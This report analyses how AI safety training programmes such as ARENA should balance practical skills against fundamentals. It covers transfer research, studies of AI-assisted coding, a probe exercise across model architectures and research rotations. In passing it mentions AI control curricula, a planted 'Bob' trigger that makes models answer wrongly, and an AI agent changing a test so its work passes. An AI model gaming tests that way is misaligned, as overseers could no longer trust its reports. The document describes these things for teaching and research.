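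Even so, Leike's advice would have served a student well. Leike told undergraduates to learn linear algebra, calculus and statistics well, and to prefer mathematics and theoretical computer science to applied courses. A student who did that and found in 2026 that the field worked on LLMs could have learned what they were missing from ARENA's material. Participants in ARENA 8.0 estimated that this would take about 9.6 weeks without teaching, which is close to the three-month catch-up time in the break-even calculation. But catching up this way only brings a person to the level of a new entrant, and it depends on somebody having already written the course.

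A syllabus can also become "obsolete" without losing much of its value. The introductory course that Richard Ngo compiled in 2022 now carries a notice calling it obsolete, because a new edition replaced it in early 2023. Some of its examples have aged, such as a model that wrote code for a simple space game, which the course presented as one of the most impressive so far. But one exercise, which used GPT-3 as its example, asked how a language model might learn a goal that leads to bad behaviour in new situations, and how anyone could test for this. That question has stayed relevant longer than GPT-3 has. In 2026 ARENA added several days of practical work on closely related questions.

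### What changed at ARENA between 2023 and 2026

ARENA's earlier courses are a closer comparison because their purpose stayed much the same. O'Rourke and McDougall describe ARENA 2.0, which ran for six weeks in May and June 2023. The table compares its taught days with those of ARENA 8.0.

| Subject | ARENA 2.0, 2023 | ARENA 8.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5 days | 5 days, optional |
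| Transformers and interpretability | 8 days | 5 days |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 5 days |
| Training at scale | 4 days | No separate unit |
| Evaluations of LLMs | None | 5 days |

Nearly everything in the first three subjects has survived. ARENA's list of 2023 exercises includes writing a backpropagation system, building a transformer, finding the parts of a small language model that identify which person a sentence refers to, and training an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. Kaieda's list of the online exercises in August 2026 includes all of these or close equivalents.

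An old exercise still being online is weak evidence of its value, though, because keeping it there takes almost no effort. The collection still includes exercises on networks trained on toy problems such as modular arithmetic. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who had worked on such networks, advised newcomers in 2025 against further research on them because he doubted that deeper findings would carry over to real models. He also described interpretability as prone to fads that last about a year. An exercise can still be good practice after the research it came from has stalled, but a programme should then teach it for the practice.

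The unit on training at scale taught participants to spread training across many chips, using libraries such as Accelerate and DeepSpeed. Participants gave the structure of its material a median score of 5 out of 10, and some complained that the libraries hid the details they needed to understand. O'Rourke and McDougall decided to drop the unit as a separate subject, move its most important parts into other chapters, and build more from scratch. They also thought the scores were low partly because the material had been tested less, so the tools may not have been the only problem.

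This case goes against one part of the sorting procedure. Most participants said they could not have learned to train models at scale without ARENA, which under that procedure is a reason to keep teaching it. But difficulty alone is a poor reason to spend class time on a skill. Students also need to have a use for it, and only some safety researchers train models on many chips.

The largest addition was the week on evaluations. Just before ARENA 8.0, the curriculum also gained material on linear probes, reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence each other and the model's answer. Another new topic was AI control, which aims to keep models from causing serious harm even if they try to. A new chapter covered misaligned behaviour in language models, as well as agents that investigate other models.

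McDougall recommends building a transformer from scratch before starting any of the new exercise sets he announced. An introduction to interpretability helps with some of the sets, and the course has no other prerequisites for any of them. Both units were already part of ARENA 2.0 in 2023, so they prepared people for several research topics that arrived up to three years later. Someone who had spent those days on the DeepSpeed library instead would have been less prepared for those topics.

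According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, new interpretability topics should be active areas of research, but the first chapter and parts of reinforcement learning don't have to be. This is a sensible way to keep a syllabus current without discarding its foundations whenever researchers' interests change.

AI coding tools have changed what the exercises are for. ARENA used to tell people to complete them without such tools, so that they would understand each calculation. McDougall now leans towards letting more people use LLMs to move quickly and choose certain exercises to do without them. He has also added exercises about research that goes wrong. In one, the student has to explain why an attempt to steer a model's behaviour failed. Diagnosing failures should stay useful for longer than typing the code, since a researcher using an AI agent still has to notice when the agent has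 changed a test to make its work pass.

None of this tests a true paradigm change, because the leading systems were neural networks trained by gradient descent throughout. The old syllabuses can't show whether backpropagation would still be useful after a move to a brain-like algorithm.

### Where teaching saves the most time

After each course, ARENA asks participants how long they would have taken to reach the same level studying alone. Each subject in the table took one week to teach. The figures are average estimates, in weeks, from ARENA's autumn 2025, January 2026 and summer 2026 cohorts.

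| Subject | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

In ARENA 8.0, the week on reinforcement learning saved each participant an estimated 2.3 weeks, while the week on evaluations saved 0.3 weeks, or about a day and a half. On these figures, an hour of teaching reinforcement learning saved more than seven times as much time as an hour of teaching evaluations.

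That ratio is an average over the whole week, so it doesn't show what one more day would add. But some participants found the lectures on reinforcement learning too condensed, which suggests that extra time would help. The subject is also a good hedge against a change of paradigm. It is older than LLMs, developers now use it to train them, and it would be central to the reward-driven agents that Silver and Sutton want to build. Few other subjects are so slow to learn alone and so useful both now and under a likely successor to LLMs. A programme with an extra day could reasonably use it to teach reinforcement learning.

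The low figure for evaluations is not a reason to drop them, since several of the people who criticised that week still wanted ARENA to keep it. They found the exercises less polished than earlier ones, and some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. These complaints fit the distinction between Inspect and evaluation design. Participants could have learned to call a model and run a library by themselves, but the guidance they wanted would still matter with different software or a different kind of AI. ARENA could move the software into preparatory notes and use the hours to critique participants' own evaluations.

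The estimated self-study time for transformers and interpretability fell from 3.5 weeks to 2.4 over three cohorts. Better AI tutors may have made self-study faster. Participants may also have learned less during the week, since some in ARENA 8.0 reported getting through only about half of the intended material after ARENA had added new topics. If so, adding current research to a fixed week made the teaching less effective. One participant asked whether the course should give interpretability less emphasis because the industry's priorities had shifted.

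Differences of less than a week are probably noise. The estimate for fundamentals dropped from 2.5 weeks to 1.6 and then rose to 2.6, although ARENA listed the same topics each time. Each course had only 26 to 29 participants, and they were guessing about something they had not done. Their guesses may also be too high. One learner, ziyuewang25, logged less than nine hours on four of the fundamentals exercises from the 2023 course, though with some parts left out. The contrast between reinforcement learning and evaluations is more trustworthy because it was large in all three cohorts.

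The averages also leave out people who would never have finished alone. One participant said that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn at all, rather than learning faster. For such people, a fixed timetable and a study partner may matter more than lectures, and a programme can provide both cheaply for subjects that people learn easily from notes.

### How much theory to learn before starting research

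Researchers disagree much more about how long to study before starting a project. Wentworth makes the fullest case for long preparation in *Study Guide*, which he wrote for students who hope to work on problems that nobody yet understands, especially AI alignment and the nature of agents. He argues that if a field's usual tools were enough to solve such a problem, somebody would already understand it, so a researcher needs ideas from many other fields.

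Wentworth prefers breadth to depth because the first encounter with a subject brings the largest benefit. A student who has taken one course in control theory may forget the details but will know what kinds of questions it answers and what to look up. He recommends subjects including convex optimisation, Bayesian probability, causal models, microeconomics, synthetic biology and dynamical systems. He also suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them, so that students practise applying ideas outside the course where they learned them.

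This looks like an excellent hedge, since hardly any of these subjects depend on how developers build AI, but learning them takes a long time. Wentworth told a commenter that most of the material took him five or six years, from high school to the end of college. He doubted anyone could cut more than a year or two from that without better teaching materials. The commenter thought someone studying independently might go twice as fast, which Wentworth found plausible for some people but didn't expect for most. He stresses that nobody has to learn everything on the list, because each subject adds something by itself.

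In the discussion *Build knowledge base first or backchain*, Thomas Kwa objected that this is too much background to learn before working on the problem. A researcher who wants to give an AI agent a desirable property, such as caution, first has to decide what caution means and whether it is the right property to want. Textbooks on probability and economics may suggest ideas but don't settle these questions, so theorems based on them are likely to be useless. Kwa recommended learning the obvious prerequisites (in Kwa's case, linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms) and picking up the rest when a project requires it.

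Kwa conceded to Wentworth that people in an established field know which mathematics has proved useful and can learn exactly that, whereas a researcher in a field without agreed methods might need any of a dozen subjects. But Kwa thought it perverse to study them all before looking at the smaller problems others have already isolated, which would narrow the list a great deal.

A second respondent, CharlesRW, defended learning some subjects from the ground up. People who learn only what a project needs save time and always know why they are learning it. However, they may learn an idea through an atypical example and then fail to recognise it elsewhere. After a paradigm change, a trainee who has met linear algebra only inside transformers might not see how to apply it to something else. CharlesRW suggested learning linear algebra and probability in their own right, and looking up most other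 things as needed.

Nanda sets a much tighter limit, advising people entering interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics, including linear algebra, building a transformer and a few standard techniques. He then advises two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that, he recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and continuing only with those that go well. The only mathematics he treats as essential is linear algebra. He recommends a little probability, information theory, optimisation and calculus, and tells most people not to bother with the rest.

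His reason is that some research skills take much longer to learn than others. A beginner finds out within minutes or hours whether code works, but may need weeks to learn when to abandon a project and months to learn which ideas are worth trying. Someone who reads for a year postpones all this feedback. Nanda's advice comes from his experience of mentoring, and he offers it for a field in which experiments are quick and cheap. It may suit theoretical research less well, since it can take months to find out that a mathematical idea doesn't work.

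Even in its most generous case, the break-even calculation justified a delay of only about 45 months, and Wentworth's programme takes five years. Protection against a paradigm change is therefore not enough reason to put off safety work for the whole programme. The case for it has to be that theoretical researchers need this knowledge to do their present work well, which is what Wentworth believes.

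The time lost to studying fundamentals also depends on when someone studies them. An undergraduate who will be at university for four years anyway can choose convex optimisation over a less useful course without delaying anything. A software engineer who has left a job to enter AI safety loses a month of possible work for every month of reading. Wentworth's list is a good guide for the student, and Nanda's limit is better for the engineer.

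No one appears to have compared researchers who followed these different paths. One commenter returned to *Study Guide* four years later, after studying much of what it recommends. They enjoyed the subjects and found them very useful for modelling the world, but still didn't know whether the subjects would help to improve it.

### Evidence from the wider labour market

Economists have better data on what happens to people whose skills go out of date. David Deming and Kadeem Noray used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers' requirements changed in each occupation, then compared the earnings of US graduates of different ages and subjects. Requirements changed especially fast in technical jobs. Graduates in applied subjects such as computer science and engineering began with a large earnings advantage over other graduates, but it shrank by more than half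 in their first ten years of work.

Deming and Noray explain this as a race between learning and obsolescence. Workers gain skill with experience while some of what they know loses its value, and in fast-changing jobs the losses cancel more of the gains. Many graduates leave these occupations as they get older. The economists found no similar decline in pure sciences such as physics and mathematics. This may be partly because more of these graduates go on to further degrees, so the finding doesn't clearly show that theory lasts longer.

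For AI safety, the early advantage may matter more than the later decline. If an advantage halves every ten years, about 81% of it remains after three, so someone with a three-year working horizon would get most of the benefit of current skills before they faded. O'Rourke and McDougall considered hands-on engineering experience a massive bottleneck for people starting a career in AI safety. They saw signs of demand for such skills in 2023, when recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic approached ARENA about promising participants directly after the course.

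However, safety tools may lose value much faster than a typical engineer's skills. ARENA warns that leading techniques can become obsolete within months. At that speed, a trainee could lose most of the benefit of a particular technique within three years, though not of general skill in programming and experiments.

Eric Hanushek and colleagues studied a similar trade-off between general and vocational education. They used 1990s surveys of men in 11 countries to compare the employment gap between generally and vocationally educated workers at younger and older ages. Vocational education made it easier to find work early in life, but this advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, where men with a general education were more likely than those with a vocational one to have a job from around age 50.

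This method compares people of different ages at one time, rather than following the same people through their careers. It assumes that the kinds of people who chose each type of education did not change much between generations. The researchers found the same pattern within groups of similar occupations in German and Austrian data, so the result is less likely to reflect only the decline of a few trades.

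Their result supports the idea that specific training helps people sooner and general training helps them later. But the benefit of general education took decades to appear, and few forecasters expect AI safety researchers to have that much time. Both studies also concern gradual economic change, during which employers can retrain people a little each year. A paradigm change could devalue many skills at once, so general knowledge might become an advantage much sooner than it did for these workers.

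Another difference weakens the case for extra theory. Hanushek and colleagues compared people whose main education was either general or vocational, while most people on a technical safety course already have a general education. In ARENA 8.0, twelve of the 26 participants had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight more had or were working towards a master's degree. For people like these, five weeks of practical training adds to a general education rather than replacing it. A course with younger or less academic trainees would have more reason to include basic mathematics and statistics, because its trainees may not have learned these subjects already.

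## Teaching so that skills carry over to unfamiliar systems

Teaching fundamentals protects trainees against a paradigm change only if they apply those fundamentals to AI systems they have never seen, and people often fail to do this. Psychologists call it transfer when people use what they learned in one setting to solve a problem or learn something in another.

Near transfer happens when people apply a skill in a setting similar to the one where they learned it, as when a trainee who has tested one language model tests its successor in the same way. Far transfer happens when the two settings seem unrelated, as when someone who learned experimental design on language models uses it to study a robot that learns by trial and error. A new AI paradigm could require either kind, depending on how much it resembles the old one.

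### Why people fail to use what they know

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, then asked them to judge circles and triangles. The practice helped very little. Decades later, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told people how a general captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once, then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Many people did not see, unprompted, that the doctor could likewise aim several weak rays from different directions. *Rethinking Transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999) describes both experiments and quotes the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who concluded that transfer is rare and depends on how similar the two situations are.

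Others were less pessimistic, partly because they were studying different things. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions for comparing such experiments. Three concern what people transfer: the type of skill, how the experimenter measures improvement, and how much people must remember without prompting. The other six concern how much the old and new settings differ in subject, place, time, purpose, social situation and medium (such as speech or writing). They considered it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. A programme therefore can't use a general rate of transfer as the retained value in a break-even calculation.

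The nine dimensions also show why success in class can mislead. A trainee who applies a method to a second AI system on the same afternoon, in the same room and at the instructor's suggestion is using it in nearly the same context in which they learned it. After a paradigm change, the same person might need the method three years later, at work, with nobody to suggest it.

Schwartz writes in *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer* that many students remember their concepts but can't tell which one applies to a new situation. Knowing why a method works can help. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes a 1908 experiment by Charles Judd, in which boys threw darts at an underwater target. Judd taught half of them how water bends light, which makes a target appear in the wrong place. At first this made no significant difference. When he changed the depth of the water, the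 boys who knew the principle adjusted better, a benefit that testing only at the original depth would have missed.

### Measuring how fast people learn

Bransford and Schwartz argue that researchers often miss transfer because they test people without books, colleagues or a second attempt. They compare this to sequestering a jury. They propose measuring "preparation for future learning" instead, meaning how quickly and well someone learns a new thing when help is available.

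In one study, ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students planned how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups produced poor plans. For example, no college student mentioned that chicks may become attached to the humans who feed them. But when researchers asked what they would want to find out, the children mostly had questions about individual eagles, such as how big they are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and predators. The college students seemed better prepared to learn, but they were older, so their education may not explain the whole difference.

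Other research found that knowing one text editor helped people much more on their second day with a new editor than on their first. Teaching people how a word processor was organised took longer than teaching them a set of procedures, but it helped them learn other programs faster. Learning speed is a suitable measure for a training programme because the value of a hedge depends heavily on how long people take to catch up.

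In *Inventing to prepare for future learning*, Schwartz and Martin (2004) tested a way to improve this kind of preparation. They taught statistics to ninth-grade students (usually aged 14 or 15). One group received scores from different distributions and had to invent a fair way to compare them. The standard way is to subtract the average from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation, which shows how unusual the score is. The other group received the same data, but the teacher showed them a graphical method and had them practise it.

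Later, all the students took a test that included a problem of this kind. For half of each group, the test contained a worked example of the standard method. The two groups did about equally well on the problem without the example, but the students who had tried to invent a method did better with it, because they learned more from it. An ordinary test, with no example to learn from, would not have shown this advantage. The results were similar in a second study, where classroom teachers gave the lessons.

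The choice of data matters in such exercises. In related work, students looked for a single number to describe how spread out a set is. They compared {2, 4, 6, 8, 10} with {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, and many used the range, which is 8 for the first set and 4 for the second. They then tried their method on {2, 2, 10, 10}. This set also has a range of 8, but its numbers are further from the middle on average than those in the first set, so the students could see that the range misses a difference in spread.

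Inventing needs to be followed by instruction. In an earlier experiment, Schwartz and Bransford had college students look for patterns in data from memory research. Those who then heard a lecture were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment than students who had summarised a textbook chapter before the same lecture. Students who analysed the data twice and heard no lecture did very poorly. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*, found that explaining physics concepts to adolescents before they tried the problems could stop them from noticing the deeper structure.

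These experiments support letting trainees attempt a problem before instructors explain it. But they mostly involved school pupils learning established subjects, and Daniel Schwartz worked on all of them. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with AI safety trainees.

### When AI writes the code

A trainee in 2026 can finish many exercises without learning much, because an AI assistant can write the code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this problem with 52 software developers. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and retrieving records and handling any that were missing.

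Everyone had written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Afterwards, both groups took a 14-question, 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. If the assistant had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on debugging questions.

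The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though four people in the group without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody in the AI group did. The median developer ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught people how the library works.

They also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and identified six patterns.

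| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
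| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People chose these patterns themselves, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway, and the groups are tiny. But the table suggests that trainees can let AI write code and still learn, as long as they then work to understand it. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

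Larger trials also suggest that what the learner does matters more than whether AI is present. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores by 48% on practice problems but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large gain.

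There is a good case that trainees who have AI write most of their code need less coding skill. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect remembering syntax to matter less, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz because they worried that syntax errors would affect the scores. Somebody who never learned Trio can ask an AI agent to use it next time. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had assumed. The experiment was also a sequestered test, since it took place within about an hour and took the assistant away, so it can't show whether the people who delegated everything would have been slow to learn Trio later, with help, once they needed it.

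This argument is strong for libraries and syntax but weaker for diagnosing failed experiments, because a researcher who can't diagnose them has to trust the agent that wrote the code. AI assistants may also be less reliable just after a paradigm change, when little has been written about the new systems, though they could improve quickly.

Trainees should let AI write most routine code, but choose the controls, interpret the results and make the first attempt at diagnosing failures themselves. When an AI assistant writes important code, they should ask it questions until they can explain the code. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second, despite stricter warnings. A short conversation about the trainee's choices would probably teach more than policing an entire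 exercise.

### Building transfer into an exercise

An exercise should begin by stating what its method assumes. People tend to keep using a familiar procedure after the reason for it has gone. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiments, participants who had learned a complicated way to measure water with jars kept using it when a simpler one would do. A trainee who has written "this works only if the weights stay fixed" can check whether that is true of a new system.

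The exercise should then change the system. Bransford and Schwartz report that people transfer a concept better after seeing it in several contexts, whereas a single detailed example can tie the concept to that example. The second system should break at least one of the stated assumptions, as {2, 2, 10, 10} did for students who relied on the range. Switching to a larger model of the same kind would teach much less.

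Trainees should attempt the problem before the instructor explains the usual method. Half an hour is probably enough, since they only need to find out what makes the problem difficult. The instructor must still explain the method afterward, or the trainees may end up like the students who never heard the lecture.

Trainees should also write down the result they expect, and why, before each experiment. None of the studies above tested this habit separately, so the evidence for it is indirect. A prediction, like an attempt at inventing a method, gives trainees something of their own to compare with the answer. Writing one down is especially useful when an AI agent can return results in minutes, before anyone has thought about what they would mean.

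### A worked exercise: testing whether a model represents a fact

Trainees first spend half an hour designing a test of whether a language model represents the fact that Tromsø is in Norway. Many will suggest asking the model, but a developer can train a model to give false answers to questions it could answer correctly. The instructor then introduces the linear probe, which reads the model's internal activity instead, and the trainees work through eight steps.

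1. They define the claim. The model represents the fact if a probe trained on other facts can separate the true statement about Tromsø from false ones.
2. They write several hundred statements of the form "The city of X is in Y". Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one, and each country appears equally often in true and false statements. They add negated versions ("is not in") and leave out Tromsø.
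3. They predict how accurate the probe will be, and how accurate a classifier that sees only the words will be.
4. They record the model's activity at the final full stop of each statement, in a middle layer. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which by this point can hold information about the whole statement.
5. They fit the probe. If **μ**₁ is the average activity for true statements and **μ**₀ the average for false ones, the truth direction is **d** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀. A new statement with activity **x** gets the score **d** · (**x** − **m**), where **m** is halfway between the two averages. A positive score means "true".
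6. They train the words-only classifier on the same statements and compare its accuracy with the probe's on statements that neither has seen.
7. They score Tromsø with Norway and with 19 other countries. A probe with no relevant information would rank Norway first one time in 20, so they repeat the test with other cities. They also check that "Tromsø is not in Norway" scores lower than "Tromsø is not in Chile". Otherwise the probe may only be detecting that Tromsø and Norway often appear together.
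8. They add **d** to the model's activity while it judges a false statement, and see whether its answer moves towards "true". A probe can find information that the model never uses.

The sixth step matters because a probe can succeed by picking up patterns in the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared truth probes published by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with a words-only classifier. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers and tested on Spanish translations scored 0.97 on two sizes of the Llama 2 model. The words-only classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, so wording could not explain the probes' success.

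Trainees then repeat the exercise on Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier words. Mamba instead keeps information from earlier words in a compressed state, which it updates as it reads. A harder version uses DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026. It starts with a block of random tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly revises the whole block. Before running anything, trainees mark which steps of the exercise they expect to still work. The table gives a suggested answer.

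| Step | On Mamba | On DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Define the claim | Survives, because it assumes nothing about architecture | Survives, but must specify whether the model is reading or writing |
| Write statements, predict, compare with wording | Survive, because the model still reads text | Survive for the same reason |
| Choose where to record | Survives, because Mamba reads in order and has a residual stream | Survives for text in the prompt; for text being written, trainees must also choose a round of revision |
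| Fit the probe | Same formula, but new data, because each model has its own internal directions | Same formula and new data, perhaps for each round |
| Test the left-out fact | Survives, because it uses only the probe's scores | Survives for the same reason |
| Change the activity | Survives, and trainees can also change the compressed state | Needs redesign, because later revisions may undo the change |

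Trainees can compare their Mamba results with a published experiment. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained Mamba and a similar-sized transformer to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on easy questions without Bob, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The type of probe used in this exercise averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer.

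These averages combine tasks with very different results. On Mamba, the probe reached 0.84 for questions about capitals but only about 0.5 for modular addition and squaring, and it scored little higher on those two tasks with the transformer. A trainee who gets a poor result on Mamba should therefore test the same fact on a transformer before concluding that the architecture is the cause.

Adding a direction to Mamba's activity also changed its behaviour, though often less than in the transformer. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods that trace circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that many of these methods were designed around attention and do not apply directly to Mamba, and that researchers still need to learn how Mamba's compressed state stores information. The probe is easier to move between architectures because it needs only a list of numbers and some labelled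 examples.

Measurements of DiffusionGemma can depend on when they are taken. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. By the fourth round its leading answer was 9. Over the next three rounds it filled in its reasoning and changed the answer to 8. A probe applied only at the fourth round would have missed this revision. Trainees can avoid this problem by putting the Tromsø statement in the prompt, which the model processes once before it starts revising. To study what the model represents as it writes, they would have to record every round, usually 12 to 16 in total.

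A familiar tool may also fail for reasons nobody understands. DiffusionGemma is mostly a standard transformer, and Engels and colleagues expect many existing methods to work on it. One of these, the logit lens, translates a model's internal activity into the words the model is closest to predicting. It worked well on the information passed between rounds, but the team struggled to get useful results from the layers within a round. The exercise should therefore have trainees test a probe on statements they already know to be true or false before they trust it on the new system.

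Both of these systems are still neural networks trained on text, so the exercise should end with two imaginary cases that trainees discuss without writing code. The first is a model like CodeBot, whose weights change after every conversation. All eight steps still work on the day of the test, but the probe may soon be out of date, so trainees need a fixed set of statements to recheck it and a rule for when to refit it. The second is a robot that learns by trial and error and doesn't read, so trainees have to replace the written statements with situations, such as a door that looks the same in every trial but is locked in half of them. They still need a clear claim, a prediction, a comparison with what the robot's cameras alone reveal, and a case they left out of training.

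## Rotating researchers across agendas

In a rotation, a trainee spends a planned period on another team's research agenda, learning that team's questions and methods from a different mentor. A class exercise can similarly move a trainee from one AI system to another in an afternoon, but a rotation involves real research and takes weeks. Research on scientists' careers also suggests that changing direction sets researchers back.

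### Forms of rotation

The lightest form of rotation is a short trial before specialising. MATS offers one in its "megastream", a group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations who share applications and often supervise projects together. Dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. The trial takes up roughly a tenth of the main programme, which lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Neel Nanda recommends throwaway projects, which serve a similar purpose within a single agenda.

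Many US doctoral programmes in the life sciences use longer trials. First-year students typically spend several weeks to about three months in each of two to four laboratories before choosing where to write their thesis.

Researchers can also rotate by taking a second placement after a first. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that looks for a theoretically grounded way to explain what neural networks do, most MATS fellows work on several projects during their stay and some work with several mentors. MATS also funds extensions of 6 to 12 months so that fellows can continue their research, but these are long enough for a placement with a different team. Year-long company residencies, such as the one Google Brain started in 2016, were also long enough for this.

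In a periodic exchange, researchers keep their main project but regularly work with other people. ARC's fellows typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating on colleagues' research or learning about it. They stay within one organisation and one broad approach, so they meet fewer unfamiliar methods than they would in an exchange between, say, an interpretability team and an evaluations team.

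Co-supervision gives a fellow a second opinion without moving them to another agenda. In some megastream projects, a co-mentor attends meetings and gives feedback while a primary mentor makes the main decisions. This takes up almost none of the fellow's research time, but it gives them no practice at starting again.

### What trainees could gain

The most immediate benefit of rotation is that it helps researchers find work that suits them. Newcomers know most agendas only from papers and reputation, which are poor guides to the daily work. Someone who loves reading about interpretability may hate sorting through thousands of features but be unusually good at designing evaluations. Trying both for a few weeks could show them this before they commit years to either one.

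Trainees who rotate pick up methods that their own team rarely uses. An interpretability researcher who spends three weeks with an evaluations team might come back with better habits for choosing baselines. Using familiar methods in a second setting should also make it easier for trainees to apply them in new ones.

After a paradigm change, the most important benefit of rotation is practice at being a beginner. A person who has entered two unfamiliar agendas may have learned to judge which papers to skip, which result to reproduce first and how soon to ask for help. This is plausible, since people who knew one text editor learned another faster, but nobody appears to have measured whether rotation helps safety researchers catch up faster.

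How well a rotation prepares researchers for a new paradigm depends on where they go. Interpretability and evaluations use different methods, but a system like CodeBot would cause problems for both, so moving between them would do little to prepare someone for that particular change. Research on robots or agents learning by trial and error shares fewer of the assumptions behind LLM research, but placements there are harder to arrange because fewer safety mentors work on those systems.

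### The pivot penalty

The largest body of evidence on changing direction comes from Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025). They measured how far each paper departed from its author's work over the previous three years by comparing the journals cited. For each period, they listed how often the author cited each journal, treated the two lists as vectors **a** and **b**, and calculated:

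pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The pivot size is 0 if a researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if there is no overlap. Suppose a researcher used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally. The vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the pivot size is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

The data cover 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, all by researchers with at least five publications. Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. For papers published in 2010, a linear fit gives a hit rate of 11.6% at a pivot size of 0 and 3.8% at a pivot size of 1, though few changes of direction are that extreme. When researchers enter a new field (out of 22 broad ones), their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, which Hill and colleagues associate with a drop of roughly 40% in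 the chance of a hit.

The link between larger pivots and lower impact also grew stronger over the five decades in 88% of 153 scientific fields. Patents show the same pattern in 76% of 127 technology classes.

Comparing papers by the same person accounts for the possibility that weaker researchers pivot more often. When Hill and colleagues did this, the penalty for 2010 papers shrank by about a third, so fixed differences between people explain part of it but not most of it. Large teams and new co-authors didn't remove the penalty either, although both were associated with higher impact overall.

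One test by Hill and colleagues resembles a small-scale paradigm change. When a journal retracts a paper, researchers who had built on it may have to change direction. The test followed about 18,500 people who had cited a later-retracted paper at least twice, excluding anyone who wrote one of the retracted papers. Compared with similar researchers, they moved further from their previous work after the retraction, by 0.037 on the pivot scale, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. If the move caused the whole fall, a forced pivot lowers the hit rate more than twice as much as the ordinary comparison suggests for the same distance. But the retraction may have hurt them in other ways, for example by making their knowledge less valuable. A paradigm change would do that too, so the combined loss is still informative.

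COVID-19 drew researchers to a new subject rather than forcing them out of an old one. Among 2020 papers on other subjects, larger pivots were associated with lower impact in about 90% of fields. Among COVID-19 papers, this was true in 60% of fields. Perhaps pivoting reduces impact less when many people are moving to the same urgent problem. But many fields had few COVID-19 papers, and chance alone would bring the share closer to half.

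Citations are an imperfect measure of useful safety research, which may prevent an accident without being widely cited. A reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, raised other concerns in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), including the timing of rewards, underexplored benefits of pivoting, and the use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots. Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when they used fields. However, their journal-based measure works less well in computer science because databases treat each year's conference as a new journal, which can make a researcher who stays in the same area appear to pivot.

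A more basic limitation for a training programme is that these figures describe papers people published after moving, whereas a trainee on a three-week rotation may publish nothing from it and then return to their main agenda. The penalty is a reason for caution about moving someone to a new agenda permanently, but it doesn't show that a short rotation harms their later work.

### What it takes to redirect a scientist

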